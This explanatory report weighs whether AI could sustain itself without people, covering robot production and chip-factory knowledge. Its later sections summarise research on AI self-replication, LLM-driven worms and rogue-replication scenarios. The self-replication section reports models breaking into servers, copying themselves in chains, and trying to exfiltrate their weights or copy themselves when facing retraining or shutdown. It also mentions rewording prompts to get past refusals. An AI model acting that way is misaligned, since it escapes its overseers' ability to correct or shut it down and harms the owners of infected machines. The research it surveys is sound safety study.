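Estimates of how many humanoid robots were sold in 2025 differ. The market research firm IDC counted about 18,000, roughly six times as many as in 2024, with total revenue of about $440 million, according to CGTN (2026). TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) reports a count of about 13,000 from Omdia, another research firm. Chinese companies made most of them. Tesla, Figure and Agility Robotics shipped only 150 each, according to Omdia figures in South China Morning Post's *China's Unitree ships more than 5,500 humanoid robots in 2025*.

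Few of these robots were replacing workers. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that humanoid output was doubling every six months, but calls this trend anomalous because it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. IDC's list of uses includes entertainment and guiding visitors as well as manufacturing and warehousing (Jiemian News, *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*).

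Sustained doubling would still produce large numbers of robots fairly soon. Suppose that factories make 10,000 robots this year and double their output every year. After ten years they would be making about 10 million a year and would have made about 20 million in total. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of robots, so this would be enough. Lee thinks that replacing people everywhere would take 100 million to a billion. At the same rate, total production would pass 100 million after a little over 12 years and a billion after about 16, which fits his estimate that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to that many robots. He and Cotra therefore disagree less about how fast factories could expand than about whether today's robots are good enough for that expansion to begin.

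Market forecasts are lower than the example. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) expects shipments of just over 510,000 in 2030, which still implies doubling about once a year. Gizmochina's *Chinese robot company AGIBOT took 39% of the global humanoid market* (2026) reports that Omdia expects nearly 2.6 million in 2035, about a quarter of the number in the example.

Denain and Rivière ask how much faster humanoid production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Much of 2028 would be spent building factories, which takes six to nine months in China at best and usually two years or more in the West. The scarcest parts would be reducers, the precision gears between a motor and a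 joint. Current supply would cover only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if other industries used none.

Manufacturing capacity therefore does not rule out Cotra's dates, provided robots become useful very soon. But people would have to build up the industry. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 workers to run them.

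### How long would the robots last?

The number of working robots depends on how long they last as well as how many are built. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn down. The table shows how many new robots would be needed each year to keep 10 million working.

| Working life of a robot | Replacements needed each year |
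|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 million |
| 1 year | 10 million |
| 1 month | 120 million |
| 1 week | 520 million |

The factories in the earlier example would make 10 million robots a year. If each robot lasted a week, they could keep only about 190,000 working at a time. If each lasted ten years, they could eventually keep 100 million working.

Nobody outside the manufacturers knows where humanoid robots fall in this range. Most of them publish no reliability data, according to Live in the Future, a website that analyses new technology. *The fake news about robots and their reliability* (Sickler, 2019) reports that makers of ordinary industrial robots claim 40,000 to 100,000 hours between failures, or about 5 to 11 years of continuous running. But those robots are mostly arms that are bolted to a factory floor and repeat the same movements.

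The public evidence for humanoids is much more modest. iFactory's *How Humanoid Robots Are Transforming Manufacturing Operations*, a software vendor's guide, reports that Figure's robots ran for 1,250 hours over 11 months at a BMW plant. The trial is useful, but its running time is only about 3 per cent of the lowest claim for industrial robots and does not show how often somebody had to fix the humanoids. eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone* reports that just over 80 per cent of new robots pass the final inspection at Figure's own factory.

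The one-week case is deliberately extreme. Many broken robots would need only a new part, and capable robots could fit it themselves. Better software can also make up for some damage. The robotics company Skild AI has shown a system that adapts when a motor jams or a limb is missing. But people or machines would still have to make and deliver spare parts.

Durability also affects how many robots companies buy, because a robot that breaks down often is expensive to own even if it is cheap to make. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks argues that machines that lift real loads cannot keep shrinking as computer chips have, so their price might fall only about fourfold. Four-legged robots are a partial counterexample, because Chinese manufacturers sell them for over 90 per cent less than Boston Dynamics does. But many of them are for inspection and surveillance, which involve little heavy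 lifting.

### The last 1 per cent of each job

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of many jobs and hire a person for the rest. Bolting a simple robot to the floor and having someone bring it parts is usually cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. People would still have to climb telephone poles, crawl under floors and free jammed machines. These tasks are also spread around the world, so if a necessary mine is in Chile, someone has to be there to do them.

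The most successful robots today fit this description. Amazon's Vulcan, a robotic arm that stores and retrieves goods at close to human speed, calls for a person when it meets an item it can't handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads boxes from containers by itself, but an employee has to bring it to the right place. In mining, Rivière and Denain report that thousands of driverless trucks haul material with minimal human oversight. But hauling is mostly navigation, which they explain is more forgiving than handling objects. A robot that is 10 centimetres off course can still cross a room but can't pick up a glass. Drones can already inspect boilers, cooling towers and power lines for the same reason, although finding a crack in a boiler is much easier than repairing it.

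Very high success rates can still leave work for people. According to IIoT World, a trade site, the Chinese company AgiBot claims a success rate above 99.9 per cent for a robot that loads tablets into testing equipment at up to 310 an hour. At 99.9 per cent, the robot would still fail about once every three hours, even though it does one fixed task in a setting the company controls. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* calculates that a factory running at 99 per cent reliability loses about five hours a month. Stopping a production line can cost tens of thousands of dollars a minute, so the monthly loss could be $3 million or more.

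Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how the part of a job that isn't sped up limits the speed of the whole. If a fraction *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. With *p* at 99 per cent, the job can never become more than 100 times faster, however large *s* is. A forum comment, *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, applies the law to AI research, where it limits the speed of progress. The last 1 per cent matters more for self-sufficiency, because with no people around it would not get done at all. If it included replacing a failed transformer, everything that the transformer supplied would stay off.

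Cotra replies that automation will stop advancing one job at a time. AI systems learned to program, converse and write essays at around the same time because developers trained them on a very broad range of text. She expects physical skills to develop the same way, with robots that can attempt whatever task comes up. They would do an unfamiliar job badly at first, then improve by trial and error. This is a good answer if robots learn to generalise as language models did. The laundry and bedroom results are early signs that they can, but the work in mines and on power grids is much more varied.

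### Could AI learn what chipmakers know?

Much of the knowledge in a chip factory is tacit, meaning that skilled workers have never written it down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

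Cotra replies that companies would profit from automating this work, so they would train AI systems on it while the workers were still there. She also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn as a new engineer does, by reading, experimenting and making mistakes.

Lee isn't sure the profits would be large. He expects chip factories have already automated most routine tasks, and that the remaining workers handle unusual ones, such as repairing a machine during the night shift. Replacing them would save their wages but might not produce many more chips. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that a shortage of trained workers is a common obstacle to building chip factories in the United States. Cotra added that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, is already struggling to meet demand. AI that could do its workers' jobs would let it build more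 factories in more places.

The shortage gives companies a strong reason to try, but it also supports Lee's point that the knowledge is hard to transfer. If American engineers with textbooks and teachers struggle to acquire it, an AI would need very good access to the people who have it. There is little public evidence either way. Cotra suggests that someone research how much of TSMC's physical work machines already do. Neither she nor Lee has a figure for how many people a chip factory needs.

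Chip factories also depend on many suppliers of chemicals, parts and equipment. Collier asked who would bother to automate the small suppliers, where there is less money to make. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do that work too, so her answer again relies on robots that can learn unfamiliar jobs.

### Are delivery robots and Waymo fair comparisons?

Lee bases much of his scepticism on two examples, one of which is Starship's small wheeled delivery robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where they were delivering lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown since then, but most places still don't have the robots. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects repair costs, the human labour they still need and thin profits. Rivière and Denain's survey likewise found that delivery robots now serve paying customers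 in several countries, but only in small areas.

This comparison is weak on profit, because a lunch delivery earns very little and a chip factory that could run without scarce specialists would be worth a great deal. Cotra also argues that the AI industry is lightly regulated and eager to adopt new technology. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities.

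Wars show how fast industry can grow when money is not a constraint. Denain and Rivière calculate that American production of fighter planes was growing by 25 per cent a year before the Second World War raised the rate to 180 per cent. But even with huge government investment, the United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing. In both cases, engineers already knew how to make the product.

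Waymo, the self-driving taxi company, is a better comparison because its main problem was reliability. Lee recalls that ten years ago its software handled about 99 per cent of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long the rest would take. Holson notes that Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

If humanoid robots followed Waymo's path, with the Physical Intelligence demonstrations of December 2025 as the equivalent of Waymo's first drives, they would become a reliable product in about 2040. If their number then doubled every year, it would reach 100 million to a billion after another 12 to 16 years, between about 2052 and 2056. This is much later than Cotra's forecast but about twenty years earlier than Lee's median of 2076. The additional twenty years in Lee's forecast have to come from other obstacles, such as the variety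 of human jobs or the need for a new kind of hardware.

The comparison could make progress in robotics look slower or faster than it will be. A driverless car can kill someone, so Waymo had to be extremely cautious, whereas a robot in an empty warehouse can usually drop a box and try again. Waymo also began long before developers had models that learn general skills from huge amounts of data. But driving is one skill, mostly navigation, and Brooks notes that people still monitor driverless taxis remotely and sometimes intervene. Waymo might therefore not have reached adequacy as Cotra defines it.

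### Could AI research speed up robotics?

To reach independence by 2036, robotics would have to develop much faster than self-driving cars did, and Cotra expects AI researchers to make this possible. She thinks that after research parity, the equivalent of millions of researchers would be working on AI instead of thousands. The most important thing they could discover is how to make AI learn from fewer examples. Holson says each step towards a more adaptable robot takes ten times as much data as the last. An AI that needed a hundredth as much data could take two of those steps without any more demonstrations.

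AI researchers would have less effect on the physical steps that take time. They could design a better robot hand quickly, but someone would have to build it, run it for months to see what wore out, and set up a factory to produce it. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion of robot production, so superhuman planners might expand it faster than they estimate. They also leave out robots building robots, which they expect to matter a great deal, but only after the first few waves of production.

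Greenblatt allows for this kind of delay. His median date for parity in physical industry and war is more than three years after his median for research parity, and Cotra's gap is about two and a half years. If either of them is right about research but AI does little to shorten the physical delays, independence could still take much longer than they expect.

### Could AI do without robots?

Cotra warns against assuming that AI would need humanoid robots. Superintelligent systems in a data centre might direct people and robots in laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines. In Planned Obsolescence, she speculates that AI systems might eventually run inside microscopic machines that, like bacteria, use common elements such as carbon and oxygen and copy themselves within hours. Ten doublings, which take ten years in the robot example, might then take a day or two.

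Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find such a technology, but he thinks it could take decades. He compares the problem to flight. Engineers can build aircraft that outperform birds in many ways, but they are nowhere near building a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch. Similarly, nobody knows how to manufacture anything like a human finger, which heals after a cut.

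Bacteria show that microscopic machines can copy themselves, but they don't run AI models or build power stations. Forecasters also have no trend to extrapolate, as they do for robot shipments. The forecast depends almost entirely on how quickly an intelligence far beyond ours could invent new technology, and Cotra and Lee disagree about that too. Robots are still learning to fold laundry, but Cotra finds it hard to put a very low probability on this route, which is partly why five years seems possible to her.

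### Counting the people AI still needs

Lee shares Cotra's guess that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain AI today. They disagree about how small that number could get before AI needed no people at all. Cotra can imagine millions of robots doing most of the physical work and only a few thousand people doing the rest. Lee doesn't think thousands would be enough, because the remaining work would be spread across so many different places.

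Lee thinks a weaker form of independence could come a decade or more before full independence. An AI could make all of a society's important decisions and direct human workers through cameras and earpieces, so the workers would need little expertise. He hopes people would refuse to live like this.

Cotra would use her proposed map of AI production to track the number of indispensable people over time. If that number were 50 million now and halved every year, it would take almost 16 years to fall to 1,000. If it fell by only a few per cent a year, that would be strong evidence against her forecast.

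Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* makes a start on the research side by dividing the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rating how far current AI automates each on a scale from 0 to 5. A similar breakdown of production would be harder to make because it would have to cover mines, power grids and suppliers in dozens of countries.

The debaters also named observations from the next two or three years that would change their minds. Cotra would expect a later date for the robot route if general-purpose robotics stagnated, or if machines did not take over more of the work of producing AI. She wants to see graphs of robot-hand quality and humanoid production. She also wants to know whether someone could build an excellent hand for $100 million, which would show whether the obstacle is knowledge or cost.

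Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. He would take a rapid rise in their numbers as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots were "not amazing". If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. Cotra puts less weight on the human shape, because specialised machines could also reduce the number of people AI needs.

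By Lee's test, the sixfold rise in robot shipments in 2025 should count as some evidence, but a robot bought for a trade show is little evidence that AI could run a mine without people. It would be more informative to count the robots doing paid work and measure how many hours each one runs before a person has to step in.

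## Can AI models already copy themselves onto other computers?

An AI system can use existing computers to copy itself, so it doesn't need robots or chip factories. In laboratory tests, several models have put working copies of themselves on other computers without human help. But in nearly all of these tests, the researchers told the model to do it, and they either gave it access to the second computer or made that computer easy to break into.

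### Copying to a computer the model could already use

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that an open-weight model from Meta had copied itself in five of ten trials, and one from Alibaba in nine of ten. With so few trials, the difference could easily be due to chance. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, the researchers had instructed both models to replicate, and the work had not yet been peer reviewed.

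In March 2025 the Fudan team followed this with *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, which tested 32 AI systems. The researchers again told each system to copy itself, without explaining how, and gave it ten trials. The target was a walled-off section of a server that the system already had permission to use. A trial counted as a success only if the copied model and its scaffolding were both running there and responding to queries, and the copy could keep running after the original stopped.

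Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves. The smallest successful model had 14 billion parameters (another word for weights), small enough to run on a personal computer, and succeeded in 10 per cent of trials. A model with 123 billion parameters succeeded in 70 per cent.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently tested their own models on parts of this process and concluded that the models could do only a few of them. The models the Fudan team tested ranked lower on public leaderboards, yet some completed the whole task. The team suggests that scaffolding may explain the difference, since the companies had published few details of theirs. The Fudan task may also have been easier. A system had to move files, install missing software and start two programs, which is routine work for a computer administrator. It didn't have to hack anything, steal its own weights or pay for a server.

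### Testing the parts separately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined a wider range of skills in 2025. Its *RepliBench* test covers obtaining resources and installing copies, as METR's definition of ARA does, and adds acquiring the model's weights and keeping access to the computers afterwards. Black, Stickland and colleagues built the test from 86 tasks in 20 groups.

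The best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups. The scoring was generous, because a model passed a task if at least one of ten attempts worked. A model that succeeded in 7 per cent of its attempts would pass about half the time (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52).

Models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency. They never got past the kind of identity check banks use, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running. Some failures may not reflect a lack of ability. A few models identified their environment as a simulation and refused to continue, and others reported finishing tasks they had never started.

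According to AISI, a model that fails at the component tasks probably can't replicate itself, but a model that passes all of them might still fail to combine them. Black and colleagues concluded that the models they tested did not pose a credible threat of self-replication.

AI models' success rate on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025, according to figures cited in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). The paper also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI now give replication less weight in their safety policies. In 2026 Anthropic removed it from the thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards. OpenAI moved it to a category that does not affect whether a model can be released.

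### Breaking in before copying

Air and colleagues work with Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley. They believe their experiment, published in May 2026, was the first in which a model had to break into another computer before copying itself there.

The researchers gave each model a server's address and instructed it to break in, find login details and install a working model. Each server had a single easy flaw, of a type common in real web applications, which the model had to find for itself. The server had no software to detect intruders, and it stored login details where an intruder could reach them, which real web applications rarely do.

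The table shows the results for five models on the first server, leaving out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | What it installed | Took control of the server | Installed a working model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 of 37 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
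| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6 to 81 per cent in less than a year, which is far too large a change to be chance. All of the improvement was in the steps after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 took control of the server every time but then usually failed to transfer the weights. The increase is therefore good evidence that models have become better at moving and running other large models, but not that they have become better at hacking, because the servers were too easy to break into to show a difference.

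The Claude models also did not copy themselves. Only the two Qwen models in the table did. The Decoder explains that models from Anthropic and OpenAI can't access their own weights, so Palisade had them install Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. To replicate, Claude would first have to get its own weights out of Anthropic, and this experiment did not test whether it could.

OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 per cent of the runs in which it cooperated. It refused in 46 of 82 runs, and if refusals count as failures, its success rate drops to 15 per cent. Refusals probably shouldn't count as failures when the concern is misuse, because a criminal can try again with a different request. Air and colleagues found that rewording the task could overcome the Qwen models' refusals.

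Qwen3.6-27B also produced a chain of copies. The researchers started it on a server in Canada with one instruction. It broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the Finnish copy did the same to one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no one intervened.

That was a single demonstration. In repeated trials, the larger Qwen model succeeded 19 per cent of the time at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. If each copy had only one try, a chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. A real copy could keep trying, but each failure would give someone another chance to notice it.

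Palisade also built a public simulator that extrapolates from these results. Live in the Future reports that in the most favourable case, Claude Opus 4.6 produces 13,000 copies within twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes, which is close to the pace of the real chain. The researchers present the 13,000 figure as an upper limit, not a forecast. It assumes that every copy can quickly find another badly protected server with powerful enough GPUs, and Air and colleagues think finding such servers would probably be the main obstacle in practice. The simulation also counts copies of Claude, whereas the real experiment copied a weaker model.

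### Would anybody notice?

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, accepted that Palisade had probably done something new, but he compared its test environments to "soft jelly". He told the Guardian, as quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, that the results might look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. He also thought that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network after every break-in would be very easy to notice.

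Air and colleagues concede in their paper that the servers lacked normal defences. Their answer to concerns about file size is stronger. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, but organisations that run AI models routinely move files that large. Copying takes 30 to 60 minutes, whereas a typical company takes ten days to detect an intruder.

O'Reilly's objection is strong for an ordinary office network, where a transfer of that size would look odd. It is weaker for computers that could run a copy, since most of those with enough GPUs belong to organisations that handle large models. But the ten-day figure covers all kinds of break-ins, including many by people who take care to hide, so it probably overstates how long such a large copy would go unnoticed.

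Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, told the Guardian that the world is fast approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. His group's experiment doesn't show that, because it ended once the copies were running.

### A worm that runs on the computers it infects

A worm is a program that spreads from one computer to another by itself. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by fixing the flaws those attacks rely on. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to devise a different attack for each machine.

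The team, led from the University of Toronto, released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines and let it run for a week each time. The network contained Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices, and the researchers had given them flaws common in company networks. On average, the worm took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 per cent of the network. (The paper reports that it took control of 73.8 per cent, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 per cent.) In some runs the copying continued for seven generations.

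On machines with a suitable GPU, the worm installed the language model along with the rest of its software. On weaker machines it installed only the software, which relied on a model running on another infected computer. Many of the copies may therefore have been incomplete, and these would have been useless if they had lost contact with the machines that had GPUs.

Guan and colleagues built the worm to spread, so their results are not evidence of whether a model would choose to spread. Clark adds that the worm had ready-made tools for the copying step. This may help explain why it copied itself to 88 per cent of the machines it controlled.

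More importantly, the model was small enough to run on a single GPU. Earlier studies had dismissed such models as too weak for this kind of attack. Small models forget what they have already tried and often lack the necessary technical knowledge. The Toronto team's scaffolding kept a record of the worm's discoveries and gave the model relevant facts when it needed them. The worm even exploited three flaws disclosed after the model's training ended, by reading the published warnings about them. A model that fails a replication test with simple scaffolding might therefore pass with better scaffolding.

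A real network would be harder for the worm to spread through in some ways, because many machines would have no flaw it could find. But the researchers deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide, whereas a criminal would include such features. The worm also spread slowly, reaching about 20 machines in a week. WannaCry, an ordinary worm released in 2017, encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days.

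### Fifteen television boxes

Palisade's copies needed a data-centre GPU, and the Toronto worm needed at least some machines with GPUs. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which examined whether a model could spread across cheap household devices instead. They ran three main experiments with different models, and no model did everything that a self-replicating AI would have to do.

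One experiment tested whether a small model could get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on eight of the nine types of machine tested, which ranged from small developer boards to Mac computers and data-centre chips.

In another, the researchers themselves split a Google model with 26 billion parameters across 15 off-brand Android TV boxes. The boxes cost about $55 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, where a token is a word or part of a word. At that speed, generating a million tokens would take about 30 days. Zhou and Freeman estimate that the model would need between 71 and 150 hours just to get itself running on new devices.

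Only the remaining experiment involved spreading from machine to machine. The researchers set up eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices and started an agent on one of them. The agent had to find another device, install a model there, get it running and repeat the process. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model completed the process without GLM-5.2's help.

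But the devices had an open connection that required no password. GLM-5.2 was also far too large to run on them, so it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, on the devices. Tom's Hardware correctly concludes that the study has not shown that a small model can replicate across household devices by itself. The models that fit on these devices can't yet manage the process.

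The study also found that copies improved when each generation left notes for the next. The success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*. Copies with identical weights can therefore still adapt by using advice written by earlier ones.

### Vendor exaggeration?

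Several security experts thought Anthropic had overstated the importance of these results. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). He didn't think running a small model on cheap televisions was a security crisis.

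The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports harsher criticism from Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system. He said the experiments involved no self-replication, no hacking and no agency. He is right that GLM-5.2 did not copy itself, and connecting to a device without a password is barely hacking. His claim about agency is less convincing, because the model found the devices and installed working software on them without a person directing each step.

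Zhou and Freeman concede much of this in their post. They describe the spreading result as an upper bound on what would happen with real devices, and they say that the controlling model ran elsewhere. They also argue that a real worm wouldn't have to rely on one model. In a passage quoted by The Indian Express, they suggest that a swarm of different models on different hardware might be a more realistic worst case.

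Michael Bailey, who studies computer worms at Georgia Tech, similarly said in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that most infected devices would probably hold only a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere. The Toronto worm already works this way on machines without GPUs. Bailey doubts that this counts as full self-replication, but the distinction would matter little to the owner of an infected device.

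Speed is a more serious weakness, though critics can overstate it. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take a single agent about 6,300 years, but the copies would work in parallel. If each group of 15 boxes took 71 to 150 hours to create another, the first group would grow to two million boxes in 17 doublings, or about 50 to 106 days. This assumes that nobody interferes and that there are always more unprotected devices nearby. Even then, Anthropic estimates that all two million boxes together would provide only as much computing power for running models as about 40 H100s, a type of data-centre GPU.

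### Could small models do it by the end of 2026?

Zhou and Freeman expect a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and they think small self-replicating models may be possible soon afterwards. They call the date a rough estimate. It depends on small models continuing to improve at their historical rate, which the researchers measured with Epoch AI's index of general capability.

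Their October results could not show whether this projection was holding, because none of the small models they tested completed the process. A higher score on the index would not show it either, since a model could match GLM-5.2 on general tests and still make mistakes over a long series of steps. The obvious check is to repeat the eight-device experiment with each new small model.

There is some reason to take the date seriously. Of the 35-billion-parameter models Palisade tested, Qwen3.5 never produced a working copy, while its successor, Qwen3.6, did so in 13 per cent of runs. Qwen3.6-27B, already below Anthropic's limit of 30 billion, copied itself in a third of its runs, but on servers with powerful GPUs, where installing a model is much easier than on a television box. The remaining problem is therefore mostly coping with weak and unfamiliar hardware.

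Outside experts disagreed more about the timing than about where AI was heading. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests AI models, told Engadget that he would have predicted the summer of 2027, but he thought Anthropic might have better information. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the possibility was reasonable to consider after three months of revelations about rogue AI activity, but she warned against treating it as a prediction because nobody knows how likely it is.

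### Do models copy themselves without being asked?

A model that can copy itself when told to might never do so on its own initiative. Several studies have looked for self-copying without instructions, and the results depend heavily on the situation the researchers created.

In 2025 the Fudan team gave AI systems an unrelated task and let them discover that people intended to shut them down. The team reports that in some cases a system then copied itself to another machine without being told to. In another study from that year, which Air and colleagues cite, agents controlled a group of linked computers and were under pressure to keep a service running. More than half of the models tried to replicate. But starting more copies of a program is a normal way to handle heavy demand, so these attempts could have been poor management rather than efforts to escape.

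An earlier experiment is harder to explain this way. Air and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity, the model tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. The researchers had constructed both the threat and the opportunity, but they had not instructed the model to escape, and the large difference suggests that the threat of retraining caused the attempts.

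In its 2025 RepliBench announcement, AISI suggested that lack of ability, more than lack of motive, might be stopping models from escaping human control. Its later results give some reason to doubt this. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as success at the task rose to 60 per cent. They think current models may have no lasting motive to replicate, but worry that training models for longer tasks could give them long-term aims, any of which would give them a reason to stay switched on.

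People can already use these models for crime. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about cybercriminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques than about AI acting by itself.

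## Could escaped copies survive on the internet, and how much damage could they do?

An AI system that copies itself onto someone else's computer may lose that computer within hours. To last, the copies have to find new machines faster than people take the old ones away. In November 2024, METR described a danger it called rogue replication, in which a model gets loose, obtains computing power, makes more copies, avoids shutdown and does harm.

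A model might escape through theft, a leak or its own efforts. For an open-weight model, this step is unnecessary because the weights are already public. Air and colleagues note that an AI acting on its own faces more barriers than one that a person deliberately releases. A person can supply the first server, some money and purpose-built scaffolding.

Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, describes the next stages in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). An AI could arrange to run on a cloud computing company's hardware, where its developer could no longer switch it off. Either the AI would pay its own bill, or the people paying would not know it was there. It could then break into more computers or find money, such as Bitcoin. Since the models AISI tested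 in 2025 never passed bank-style identity checks, a copy might have to borrow or steal a person's identity.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, expects evolution to help the copies, because those that hid better or earned more would displace the rest. For this to happen, copies with identical weights would have to differ in other ways, such as in their tools, notes and instructions. The paper also claims that shutting down servers would become ineffective once an AI could replicate reliably. That is too strong, because shutting down a server still removes whatever is running on it. The effectiveness of shutdowns would depend on how fast people could carry them out.

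### Growth against removal

If each copy makes another every three days and nobody removes any, one copy becomes 1,048,576 after 20 doublings, or 60 days. Three days is a reasonable figure to try because Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to have "a doubling time of days", as quoted in the Tom's Guide article *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*.

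Now suppose people are also removing copies. Copying alone would double the population every *D* days, and clean-up alone would halve it every *H* days. After *t* days, the population is its starting size multiplied by 2^(*t*/*D* − *t*/*H*). It grows if *H* is longer than *D* and shrinks if *H* is shorter. The table starts with 1,000 copies and keeps *D* at three days.

| Time for clean-up alone to halve the population | What happens to the population | Copies after 60 days |
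|---|---|---|
| No clean-up | Doubles every 3 days | About 1 billion |
| 6 days | Doubles every 6 days | About 1 million |
| 3 days | Stays level | 1,000 |
| 2 days | Halves every 6 days | About 1 |

If copying and removal happen at random and at steady rates, *H* divided by *D* is also the average number of new copies each copy makes before somebody removes it. Epidemiologists apply the same test to a disease, which spreads if each case causes more than one other. When *H* is six days and *D* is three, each copy makes two more on average. But there is still a 50 per cent chance that a single copy and all its descendants will be removed, because someone may find it before it has copied itself. With ten separate copies, the chance that all of them and their descendants will be removed falls to about one in a thousand. Defenders therefore have a much better chance of removing every copy in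 the first few days than later.

The model leaves out two things that matter in practice. Copies run out of suitable machines, which slows their growth, and defenders can sometimes remove many copies at once, for example by fixing a flaw they all relied on.

### What ordinary botnets show

Botnets give some idea of how escaped copies might spread across the internet and be removed from it. A botnet is a network of hacked devices that carry out an attacker's orders while their owners keep using them.

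Mirai, a program that took over cameras and other connected devices in 2016, infected more than 65,000 of them on its first day, according to *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. It peaked that November at more than 600,000, only about nine times the first day's total, so the early pace did not last.

Another botnet grew more slowly and became much larger. In *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks*, Jacobs (2025) reports that it grew from 74,000 Android TV devices in 2023 to more than 10 million in 2025, when Google told a court that it had dismantled the network. The botnet doubled about seven times in roughly two years, or once every three or four months. It could become this large despite its slow growth because infected devices were removed even more slowly, as few people check whether their television has been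 hacked.

Devices can remain vulnerable after the botnet controlling them is broken up. After an American indictment in August 2025, criminals quickly drew up to 95,000 freed machines into new campaigns, and one rival botnet captured more than a quarter of them. A machine that has lost one AI copy could likewise pick up another. But AI copies would have to compete for these devices with criminals who already know how to take them over.

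Police can also act on a large scale. In March 2026 the United States, Germany and Canada acted together against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices in total. But those botnets had human operators, whom police can arrest. Air and colleagues write that there is "no single off switch" for an AI that spreads by itself.

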